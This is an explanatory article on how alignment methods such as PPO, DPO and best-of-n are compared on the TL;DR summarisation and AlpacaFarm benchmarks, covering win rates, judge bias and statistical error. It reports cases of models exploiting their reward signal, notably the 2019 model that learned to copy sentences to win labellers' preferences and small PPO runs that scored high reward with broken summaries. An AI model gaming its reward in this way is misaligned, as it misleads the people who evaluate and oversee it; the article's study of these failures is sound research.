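# Benchmarks for comparing methods that learn from human feedback: TL;DR summarisation and AlpacaFarm

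## What is being compared when alignment methods are compared?

A large language model is first trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can then continue a forum post fluently, but it hasn't been trained to summarise the post well or answer the question in it. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training uses human preferences, in which people read two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. For the benchmarks below, an alignment method is a procedure that uses such preference data to make a model produce outputs people are more likely to prefer. Elsewhere, "alignment" covers everything that goes into getting an AI system to do what people want.

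Two benchmarks have shaped how researchers compare these procedures. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had models summarise Reddit posts and paid people to compare the summaries. The task is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read". Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used general instructions and replaced the paid people with prompted language models. Both report a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's output to that of a fixed comparison. Because a win rate describes one trained model, measured against one comparison by one judge, much of the difficulty in interpreting these benchmarks is inferring how well the method itself works.

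### From preferences to a trained model

The usual sequence starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. For TL;DR, the examples were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Imitation limits quality because the model learns from poor examples as well as good ones, and training penalises an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym. Researchers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. They use these pairs to train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that produces a single score for a whole output. The last step is optimisation, which changes the language model, or the way outputs are drawn from it, to raise the scores.

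A label records who won and leaves out the margin. To turn labels into scores, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that output A beats output B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to every output's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 can be interpreted only relative to a chosen zero. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries.

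The assumption is strong enough to imply that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C about 77.8% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) work out in *Preference learning made easy*. Real judges may not satisfy it. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested large language models prompted to say which of two outputs is better. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of three models at a time, its verdicts broke transitivity on 4% to 8% of the instructions, for instance by putting A over B, B over C and C over A. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the share was above 20%. The cycles disappeared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, which suggests that the assumption is less of a problem for ranking whole models than for single comparisons.

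Reward models are also fairly inaccurate. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the TL;DR pipeline with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. On held-out pairs, their smallest reward model (1 billion parameters) picked the human-preferred summary 63% of the time and their largest (6.9 billion) did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose with the difference between the two rewards, as expected from the logistic curve, but Huang and colleagues still judged the models under-calibrated.

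### The methods

Below, r(y) is the reward model's score for an output y, p(y) is the probability of y under the model being trained, and p₀(y) is the probability of y under the SFT model.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers most often use to raise a reward model's score. It draws outputs from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a limit on how far each update can go. It maximises the average of

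r(y) − β · log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The second term is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. At the β of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, a summary that is a hundred times more probable than under the SFT model loses 0.23 units of reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score.

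DPO, direct preference optimisation, does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that PPO's objective has an exact solution: the best model gives each output a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Read backwards, this expresses the reward as β · log[p(y) / p₀(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the constant cancels when one subtracts one output's reward from another's. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula yields something that ordinary training can maximise directly, the average over preference pairs of

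log σ( β · log[p(A) / p₀(A)] − β · log[p(B) / p₀(B)] )

where A is the preferred output, B the rejected one and σ the logistic function. DPO and PPO thus aim at the same ideal model, though they can land in different places. Zhang and Ranganath show that the DPO objective can improve while the win rate falls, because the objective covers only the outputs in a fixed dataset, and training may meanwhile shift probability onto bad outputs that appear in no pair.

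Best-of-n does not change the SFT model. It draws n outputs for each prompt and returns the one with the highest r(y). With a perfect reward model and no ties, best-of-16 would beat a single draw from the same model 16 times out of 17, so any lower win rate is due to errors in the reward model. The method uses more compute at inference because every query needs n outputs.

Expert iteration does the extra sampling of best-of-n during training, rather than every time the model is used. The researcher runs best-of-n on new prompts, then fine-tunes the SFT model on the selected responses, maximising their average log p(y). Dubois and colleagues ran one round, but other versions repeat the process with the improved model.

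The simplest method is fine-tuning on preferred outputs only. It discards the rejected output in each pair and continues supervised fine-tuning on the other, maximising the average of log p(A). Rafailov and colleagues call it Preferred-FT, and Dubois and colleagues run it as Binary FeedME. Zhang and Ranganath prove a limit on how much it can improve the starting model. If both outputs in each pair come from the starting model, a perfectly trained model's win rate against it is 50% plus twice the variance in win rate among the starting model's own outputs. This comes to 67%, the same as best-of-2, when the outputs fall into a strict order of quality and the labels follow that order without error. It is lower if the labels are noisy or the starting model's outputs are all about equally good.

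### Why the score is a win rate

A program can mark an arithmetic test against an answer key, but nobody can write such a key for a summary of a stranger's first date, or for AlpacaFarm's instruction to turn a famous speech into a rap song, because many quite different outputs would serve. Researchers in summarisation long relied on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues considered it a rough proxy for quality and cited earlier criticism that it agrees poorly with human judgments. The reference is also only one person's attempt, and once people prefer a model's summaries to the references, closeness to the reference is the wrong target.

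The reward model's score is also unsuitable for comparing methods, because PPO and best-of-n are designed to raise it. Rafailov and colleagues could plot true reward in one controlled experiment because they used a sentiment classifier to generate the preferences, which made the classifier's score the true reward by definition. They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they used win rates.

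There is also a theoretical case for the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, only a win rate meets two conditions for an evaluation based solely on preference data. First, for a single prompt and pair of outputs, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's output. Second, the evaluation must weight prompts and outputs in proportion to how often they occur. The proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so it does not show that those preferences reflect accuracy or usefulness.

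### Five choices behind the number

Each win rate is measured with a particular choice of prompts, comparison output, judge, base model and sampling settings. Changing any of these can shift the win rate by more than the typical gap between two methods.

The clearest example is the judge, whose instructions can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between summaries from their DPO model and summaries from a PPO model. DPO won 47% of the comparisons when the prompt asked which summary better captured the important information, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human volunteers preferred the DPO summary in 58% of comparisons.

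Sampling settings can matter even more. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token. In the same study, people compared summaries from one PPO model at temperatures 0 and 1, and preferred the temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time. A comparison that ran one method at its best temperature and another at an arbitrary one would mostly measure the effect of temperature.

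On TL;DR, the comparison output is usually the Reddit user's own summary, and in AlpacaFarm it is an answer from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of comparison model affects a ranking about as much as the choice of judge does. They tried 22 comparison models on a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. Models from the middle of the ranking worked best for comparison.

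A method's final win rate depends partly on the model it starts from. Under AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, SFT alone raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's win rate from 11% to 37%, and PPO then raised it to 47%. Only the second gain reflects PPO's effect. A paper that reports a high win rate for its new method may have shown very little about the method if it used a stronger base model or easier prompts. The sensible comparison is the gain over a shared SFT model, with everything else the same.

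### How large a gap means something

Even with all five choices fixed, the prompts are only a sample of those the researchers might have used. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a win rate w on n prompts as √(w(1 − w)/n). On AlpacaFarm's 805 evaluation prompts, a win rate of 47% has a standard error of √(0.47 × 0.53 / 805), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43.5% to 50.5%.

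Suppose a second method scores 45%. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval for the two-point gap runs from −3 to +7. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about two times in five. A two-point lead like this is therefore only weak evidence that the higher-ranked method is better.

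But the results are not independent, because both methods answered the same prompts. On some prompts both methods lose to the comparison model, and on others both beat it. These prompts cancel out of the difference, so only those where the two verdicts differ can separate the methods. A two-point lead on 805 prompts is a margin of about 16 prompts. If the verdicts differ on 200 prompts, the methods split them 108 to 92, and the standard error of the margin is √200, or about 14 prompts, so a lead of 16 could easily be due to chance. If the verdicts differ on only 66, the split is 41 to 25, the standard error is about 8, and the lead is just significant at the conventional 5% level. The independent calculation in effect assumes that the verdicts differ on about 400 prompts, regardless of how many actually do.

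A paired comparison uses this information and needs only the verdict for each prompt, which a published table with one error bar per method does not include. For readers who have only such a table, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score. Here that would be 1.8 points, about the same as in the case of 200 differing verdicts, and the two-point gap would still not be statistically significant. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for preferences.

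Reliably detecting a small difference between two models takes more data than either benchmark has usually offered. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the prompts on which the verdicts differ, a test needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the verdicts differ on a quarter of all prompts, the benchmark needs nearly 2,500 prompts.

These calculations cover only the variation that comes from which prompts were chosen and which outputs were sampled for them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also accounts for the variation that comes from the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. In applications to safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Collecting more prompts makes this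 understatement worse, because the ordinary error shrinks while the variation between judges stays the same. Training a method again from a different random seed also yields a different model, and an error bar from a single run doesn't include that variation. Huang and colleagues trained each of their models from four seeds.

### Labels that train and labels that grade

A preference label can be used in training, where it determines which outputs a method makes more likely, or in evaluation, where it counts towards a win rate. The same kind of annotator can supply labels for both, and papers often refer to "human feedback" or "GPT-4 preferences" without saying which use they mean. Experiments on the two benchmarks have used every combination of human and model labels for training and evaluation.

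| Experiment | Training labels from | Evaluation labels from |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, TL;DR | People | People |
| Rafailov and colleagues, TL;DR (main results) | People | GPT-4 |
| Dubois and colleagues, simulated pipeline | Language models | Language models |
| Dubois and colleagues, human pipeline | People | People |
| Dubois and colleagues, models trained in simulation and tested on people | Language models | People |

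Label errors have different consequences in grading and in training. Suppose an annotator's verdict flips at random a quarter of the time. In grading, a true win rate of 60% is then measured as 55%, while a true 50% stays at 50%. The gap halves, but the methods keep their order, and more prompts can make up for the lost precision. In training, the same flips produce a worse reward model, and a method that optimises strongly for that model's scores can end up with worse outputs. Dubois and colleagues flip a quarter of AlpacaFarm's training labels to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators, but do not flip the evaluation labels.

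Systematic bias is more troublesome than random error, particularly when the same annotator provides both the training and evaluation labels. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators favoured outputs from the same model that powered the annotator. A capable method trained on a biased annotator's labels will learn the bias, and its win rate will rise if the same annotator evaluates it. Evaluation labels from people show how much of that rise remains with a different annotator, although people have biases too, and a method trained on human labels can learn those just as well.

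## How does the TL;DR summarisation benchmark work, and what did it first show?

Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of forums, called subreddits, each on its own topic. People who write long posts often add a line beginning "TL;DR" that gives the gist for anyone who won't read the rest. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) noted that this habit had produced a large supply of posts summarised by the people who wrote them, at no cost to researchers. Their corpus holds about 3 million posts. To turn a post into a test, a researcher removes the writer's summary, gives the model the subreddit, title and post, and ends the prompt with "TL;DR:" so that the natural continuation is a summary.

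The people who wrote these posts weren't writing for a dataset, and their summaries vary in quality. Huang and colleagues reproduce one that a reader can follow but a careful writer could easily improve. It includes the words "fell in love with another person; admitted it; would like it to disappear".

### Labellers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used the corpus to test whether a model could learn to summarise from human choices. They started from the company's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and hired labellers through Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. For each post, a labeller saw four summaries and picked the best. The researchers told labellers that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in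 the text. The main model was trained on 60,000 of these choices. Labellers made many of them during training, judging the model's latest summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

On 1,024 test posts, with a majority of three labellers deciding each comparison, the trained model beat the Reddit users' own summaries 96% of the time and a supervised model 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues were worried by the win rate against the users' summaries, and on examining the model's output they found that it had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. It did show some skill in choosing them, since it opened with the post's first three words in 28% of cases overall but in only 0.2% of cases where the post began with filler such as "hi" or "okay". But labellers preferred a baseline that simply copied the first three sentences of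 the post, choosing it over the trained model 55% of the time and over the Reddit users' summaries 97% of the time.

The researchers did not share these preferences. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they described the users' summaries as accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They thought labellers wanted to work quickly, and checking that a sentence appears in the post is much quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful. The instructions penalised invented information but did not mention copying. Because the labels were needed during training, Scale AI typically had to return them within about 30 minutes, which left little time to catch anyone who checked only for copied sentences.

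The labellers had some basis for preferring the copied summaries. When the researchers checked summaries of 30 posts for accuracy, 26 of the copying model's summaries made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. Labellers comparing those two models were therefore often choosing between an accurate summary and an inaccurate one. Accuracy can't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to the users' own summaries, which the researchers considered accurate.

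Agreement rates confirmed that the two groups applied different standards. Two authors picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, and two labellers did so 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For an author and a labeller, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% in their detailed table and 46% in the main text. Either way, the labels were a poor guide to what the researchers meant by a good summary. Since Scale AI's labellers had supplied both the training and the evaluation labels, the 96% largely measured how well the model had learned their habits. The researchers called this kind of evaluation "perilous".

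### Rebuilding the dataset

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at the same company, returned to the corpus a year later with larger models and a new approach to labelling. The usual alternative was a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but journalists put the main facts at the top, so copying the opening sentences already gives a strong summary. Even the new feedback-trained models scored half a point to a point below that baseline on a seven-point scale when tested on news, according to a review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. On Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly, although in 2019 it had beaten the users' summaries almost every time on the same corpus. The filtering described below changed the posts somewhat, but I would not expect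 that to reverse such a lopsided result. The change in labellers and instructions is the likelier cause.

Stiennon and colleagues filtered 3 million posts down to 123,169. They kept only subreddits that a general reader could understand, and dropped posts that were too long for the models or dealt with topics such as suicide. They also required the user's own summary to be between 24 and 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on comparisons. About two-thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. Roughly 5% of the posts went into a validation set, which left 116,722 for supervised fine-tuning. The models' task was to write a summary of under 48 tokens that conveyed the post as faithfully as possible to someone who would read only the summary.

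### How the labelling worked

The researchers first compared summaries themselves so that they could explain what they wanted. They then hired about 80 contractors and, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed the financial reason to rush. During onboarding, new labellers practised on comparisons that the researchers had already judged.

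For each comparison, a labeller first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This order matters because someone who already knows the story will fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them. The labeller then read the post and used a 9-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. The reward model learned only from which summary won, but the researchers used the confidence ratings to filter the validation labels. They labelled some comparisons themselves and worked out how confident each labeller had to be for an expected 80% agreement with the researchers. They then selected reward models using only validation labels above that threshold.

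Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but 10% to 20% of each person's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. They discussed disagreements in a chat room and on video calls, and stopped using the labellers who did worst. They also switched from collecting labels during training to collecting them in large batches, and retrained the models on all the labels so far before sending out the next batch. This gave them time to check the work.

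Stiennon and colleagues report releasing 64,832 comparisons, but the training portion that Huang and colleagues used contains 92,858. A NeurIPS reviewer of the Stiennon paper could not work out the total from it. The training comparisons cover 47 pairings of summary sources (particular models, or the Reddit users), and the validation comparisons cover 241. A reward model's validation accuracy therefore depends partly on how well it scores kinds of summary that were absent from its training data.

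### What 73% agreement allows

On pairs of summaries from one of the supervised models, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers therefore matched the researchers' judgment about as well as another researcher would have. Across the training data, two labellers agreed about 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 2019 figures aren't directly comparable because people then chose among four summaries, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed.

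The remaining disagreement limits how large a method's advantage can look. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, and that each labeller independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

Setting this to 72% gives an e of about 17%. A method that produced the better summary for every post would then have a measured win rate of only 83%. For lower win rates too, the measured distance from 50% would be 1 − 2e, or about 0.66, times the true distance.

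Under this model, the majority vote of three labellers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, up from 72% for one labeller. Stiennon and colleagues measured a rise from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs that divide people evenly, extra votes would not have helped, because a majority vote on such a pair is as random as a single vote.

Some pairs do divide people evenly, though. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) examined the comparisons that several people had labelled. Two summaries of a post about planning a road trip, both asking whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, received 11 votes each. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 votes went to the summary that explained he was separated but still living with his wife. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement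 depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two summaries. When the summaries are equally good, or people want different things from a summary, an even split is the right answer.

The 83% is therefore not a strict cap, because a method whose summaries are plainly better will produce more pairs like the second one and can score higher. The copying model of 2019, for example, reached 96% even though its labellers agreed much less. The problem is worse when two good methods compete. Researchers' agreement fell to about 65% when they compared two summaries from the same feedback-trained model. By the same calculation, this shrinks a true advantage to about 55% of its size, and detecting it takes more than three times as many prompts as with perfect labels.

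Agreement between labellers is also a more realistic standard than 100% for judging reward model accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured 69% accuracy for their largest reward model, while two labellers agreed only about 72% of the time, though on a different mix of pairs.

Discarding the contested pairs before training may not improve a reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but the most accurate came from a set with the full range of agreement, ahead of the set with the highest. They suggest that a model benefits from seeing both easy and difficult cases. Their sets were small, so the result may not hold for the full dataset.

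### The main result

Stiennon and colleagues used the new comparisons to train GPT-3-style models with PPO. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model was 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. If the simple error model above holds, the 61% and 43% correspond to true win rates of about 67% and 39%, so noisy labels probably made the gap between those two models look smaller than it was.

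A win rate doesn't show in what respect the summaries were better, so labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes
- accuracy, meaning whether the post supports what the summary states
- coherence, meaning how easy the summary is to read on its own
- overall quality

The feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four measures, with the largest gain in coverage. Labellers gave summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for summaries by Reddit users.

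That last figure shows that the users' summaries were a low standard to beat. OpenAI therefore cautioned that the models had probably not reached human-level performance, even though they beat these human-written references. It also warned that the models still produced inaccurate summaries.

The weak references also complicate the comparison with supervised learning. The supervised models imitated summaries that labellers rated perfect less than a quarter of the time, while the feedback-trained models benefited from tens of thousands of careful judgments. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the obvious control, which was to spend a similar amount on excellent human-written summaries and fine-tune on those. Their experiment shows that feedback improves greatly on imitating Reddit users, but not how much it would improve on imitating skilled writers.

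It is also hard to say why the 2020 models were so much better than the copying model of 2019. The NeurIPS reviewers observed that the technique was nearly the same, and one asked for the earlier system as a baseline. Between the two studies, the team had changed the model size, the starting point for reinforcement learning, the filtering of the posts and the labelling. Labellers agreed more closely with researchers in the later study, which is good evidence that the labels improved, but no experiment measured how much the better labels contributed.

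Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of paid work. One NeurIPS reviewer remarked that the system was out of reach for many researchers. OpenAI replied to such concerns by pointing out that the smaller model had beaten a much larger supervised one, and so offered a cheaper way to get good summaries than scaling up. Later researchers could also avoid the labelling costs by using the released comparisons, and short posts with short summaries take little compute to train on. Huang and colleagues add that bad summaries are fairly easy to recognise, since they usually leave out something important or get it wrong.

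### Why word overlap lost its place

*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) defines several versions of ROUGE, the word-overlap score. ROUGE-N is the fraction of the reference's N-word sequences that also appear in the summary. A companion version is the fraction of the summary's N-word sequences that also appear in the reference, so padding lowers the score. Researchers often combine the two. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

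Suppose the reference summary is "I crashed my dad's car". The summary "I washed my dad's car" gets the story wrong, but it shares four of the reference's five words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 80%. "I wrecked my father's vehicle" is accurate but scores 40%. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, the first summary scores 50% and the second scores zero.

The 2019 study had already found that ROUGE and human judges ranked models differently. The supervised model scored 11.9 and the copying model 11.2, averaged over three versions of ROUGE, yet labellers preferred the copying model 97% of the time. This was poor evidence against ROUGE, however, because the researchers thought the labellers were wrong about copying, which made their preferences an unreliable measure of quality.

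Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from supervised models, labellers chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from feedback-trained models, they did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs. A plausible reason for ROUGE's drop is that it can detect a summary that misses the point entirely, because such a summary shares few words with the reference. Once both summaries cover the main points, the remaining overlap mostly reflects whether the model happened to choose the same words as the Reddit user.

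One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the feedback-trained models also had high ROUGE scores, so ROUGE might track human satisfaction after all, and training directly on it might have worked just as well. The high scores are compatible with the agreement figures, since a metric can separate good models from bad ones on average and still be useless for choosing between two good summaries. The published paper addresses the suggestion of training on ROUGE with an experiment that used best-of-n to select summaries, once by ROUGE and once by the reward model. Summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a clearly lower level of human preference.

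## How have later methods been compared on TL;DR?

When Stiennon and colleagues tested a method on TL;DR, people compared every pair of summaries. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, wanted to test several methods at a range of temperatures. This required many more comparisons, so they used GPT-4 for almost all of them. Their evidence that GPT-4 could replace human judges was a small study with volunteers. The later experiments in this section also use automatic judges, but the volunteers checked only GPT-4.

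### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues started with a public version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had already gone through SFT on Reddit users' summaries. From this starting point, they trained separate models with DPO, with PPO, and by fine-tuning on preferred outputs only. The preference pairs, released by Stiennon and colleagues, contain other models' summaries, so DPO learned from outputs that GPT-J might never have produced. PPO could also train on Reddit posts that had no preference labels.

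A method's score was the percentage of test posts on which GPT-4 preferred its summary to the Reddit user's own. At temperature 0, DPO scored about 61% and PPO about 57%. DPO's best score was also higher than best-of-n's, which stopped improving somewhere between 64 and 128 samples per post. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries barely improved on the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned DPO's β, so more tuning might have widened its lead.

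The methods differed more in how temperature affected their scores. PPO did best at temperature 0, and at high temperatures its score could fall to that of the base GPT-J model. DPO's score held up much better. Testing only at temperature 0 would have missed this difference, which matters to anyone who wants varied outputs, and testing only at temperature 1 would have made PPO seem to achieve almost nothing.

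DPO also did better than PPO on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither model had trained on. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, a wider gap than on Reddit posts.

### Checking GPT-4 against volunteers

For the human study, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford. Each compared 25 pairs of summaries. In every pair, one summary came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, and the other came from one of three sources chosen to cover a wide range of quality.

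GPT-4 judged the same match-ups with two versions of the question. In the simple version, it had to choose the summary that did a better job of giving the post's most important points. The concise version added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and "A good summary is both precise and concise." In both versions, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison before naming a winner, and the order of the two summaries was random.

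| Result against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple question | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise question | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | one rater per pair | 87% |
| Agreement between a person and GPT-4, simple question | 70% | 77% | 86% |
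| Agreement between a person and GPT-4, concise question | 67% | 79% | 85% |

For SFT and for PPO at temperature 1, the win rates from both questions fell on the same side of 50% as the win rate from the volunteers' judgments. For DPO, only the win rate from the concise question did.

Random errors by GPT-4 would have pulled DPO's 58% win rate with human judges towards 50%, but not below it. A result below 50% requires either a bias against DPO's summaries or bad luck with a small sample, and there is some evidence for both. Rafailov and colleagues found that with the simple question GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. In one of their examples, a teenager regrets being ungrateful to their parents. PPO's summary includes nearly the same question twice, about how to make them happy after university, while DPO's includes a single question about what to do for birthdays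 and Christmas. The DPO comparison also had only 150 pairs of summaries, most of them read by two people. If GPT-4 judged each pair once, its win rates have a standard error of about 4 points, so neither 47% nor 54% is clearly different from 50%. The human result is only slightly more certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%, after allowing for the fact that two verdicts on the same pair tend to agree.

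The main experiment used the concise question because its win rates were generally closer to the volunteers', even though the volunteers had been asked the simple question. Judgments made with the concise question matched individual people's answers slightly less often than those made with the simple one on two match-ups, and slightly more often on the third. Its win rates were closer because its errors cancelled out more evenly, which might not happen with another pair of methods.

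The wording of the question put to GPT-4 matters for the headline result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a method that beats the users' summaries 61% of the time should win about 54% of direct comparisons with one that beats them 57% of the time. With the concise question, GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time, which is consistent with the main experiment. With the simple question, it preferred DPO only 47% of the time, so PPO might well have come out ahead if the main experiment had used that question. Rewording the question moved the result by 7 points, more than the 4 points that separated the methods. The difference between PPO at temperature 0 and at temperature 1 was large enough for GPT-4 to detect with either wording.

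GPT-4 also found a larger gain for PPO than people did. The volunteers preferred PPO to SFT in 57% of comparisons, and GPT-4 in 68% with the concise question and 73% with the simple one. Noise in the volunteers' choices could explain part of the gap. They agreed with each other only 65% of the time in the DPO match-up, and under the error model used earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, that much noise would reduce a true win rate of 63% to 57%. Whatever the cause, win rates from GPT-4 can't be compared directly with win rates from people, even for the same summaries.

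Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That holds for the DPO match-up, where chance agreement is about 50%. The 85% to 87% agreement on the temperature match-up is weaker evidence than it looks, because people chose the temperature-0 summary 83% of the time, and two judges who picked it at random at that rate would agree on 72% of pairs.

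### An open reproduction with a different judge

For their 2024 reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' results, Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models trained on public data, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO from four random seeds. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas the original team had searched for good settings at every stage. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge and gave it a variant of the concise question that dropped the sentence about being precise and concise and added an instruction to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence. Rafailov and colleagues' volunteers had not tested that model or that wording.

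Larger models did better at every stage, with higher ROUGE scores after SFT, reward models that matched human labels more often, and more comparisons won after PPO. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to those written by Reddit users nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

Two of the four training runs at the smallest model size, 1 billion parameters, failed badly. They earned high rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Training with only one seed could therefore have made the method look effective or useless.

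The choice of judge may also have contributed to the improvement with size. Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' preferences with GPT-3.5's on the same pairs. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the two larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. PPO trains a model to produce outputs that its reward model scores highly, so the rise in win rate may partly reflect the larger reward models' closer agreement with GPT-3.5, as well as better summaries.

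Huang and colleagues trained DPO models at all three sizes and measured how often the reward implied by each model's probabilities picked the summary that people preferred. At every size, it did so less often than an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs in the same order. They suggest this may be because an ordinary reward model gives one score at the end of the summary and can change it easily through its final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many separate tokens to express the same preference. The result is a reason to doubt that the two approaches are equivalent in practice, but the study does not rank DPO against PPO or show that DPO writes worse summaries.

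### Forty-seven pairings and 241

The accuracy figures in this comparison come from the validation labels, which cover 241 pairings of summary sources. The training labels cover 47, so most of the validation pairings are new to the reward model. An ordinary held-out sample would have contained the same 47 pairings as the training data.

This makes the validation set harder and more relevant. During PPO, the reward model has to score summaries from a model that keeps changing and whose output doesn't exactly resemble any of the training sources. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairings is therefore a better guide to how well it will score those summaries than accuracy on familiar ones.

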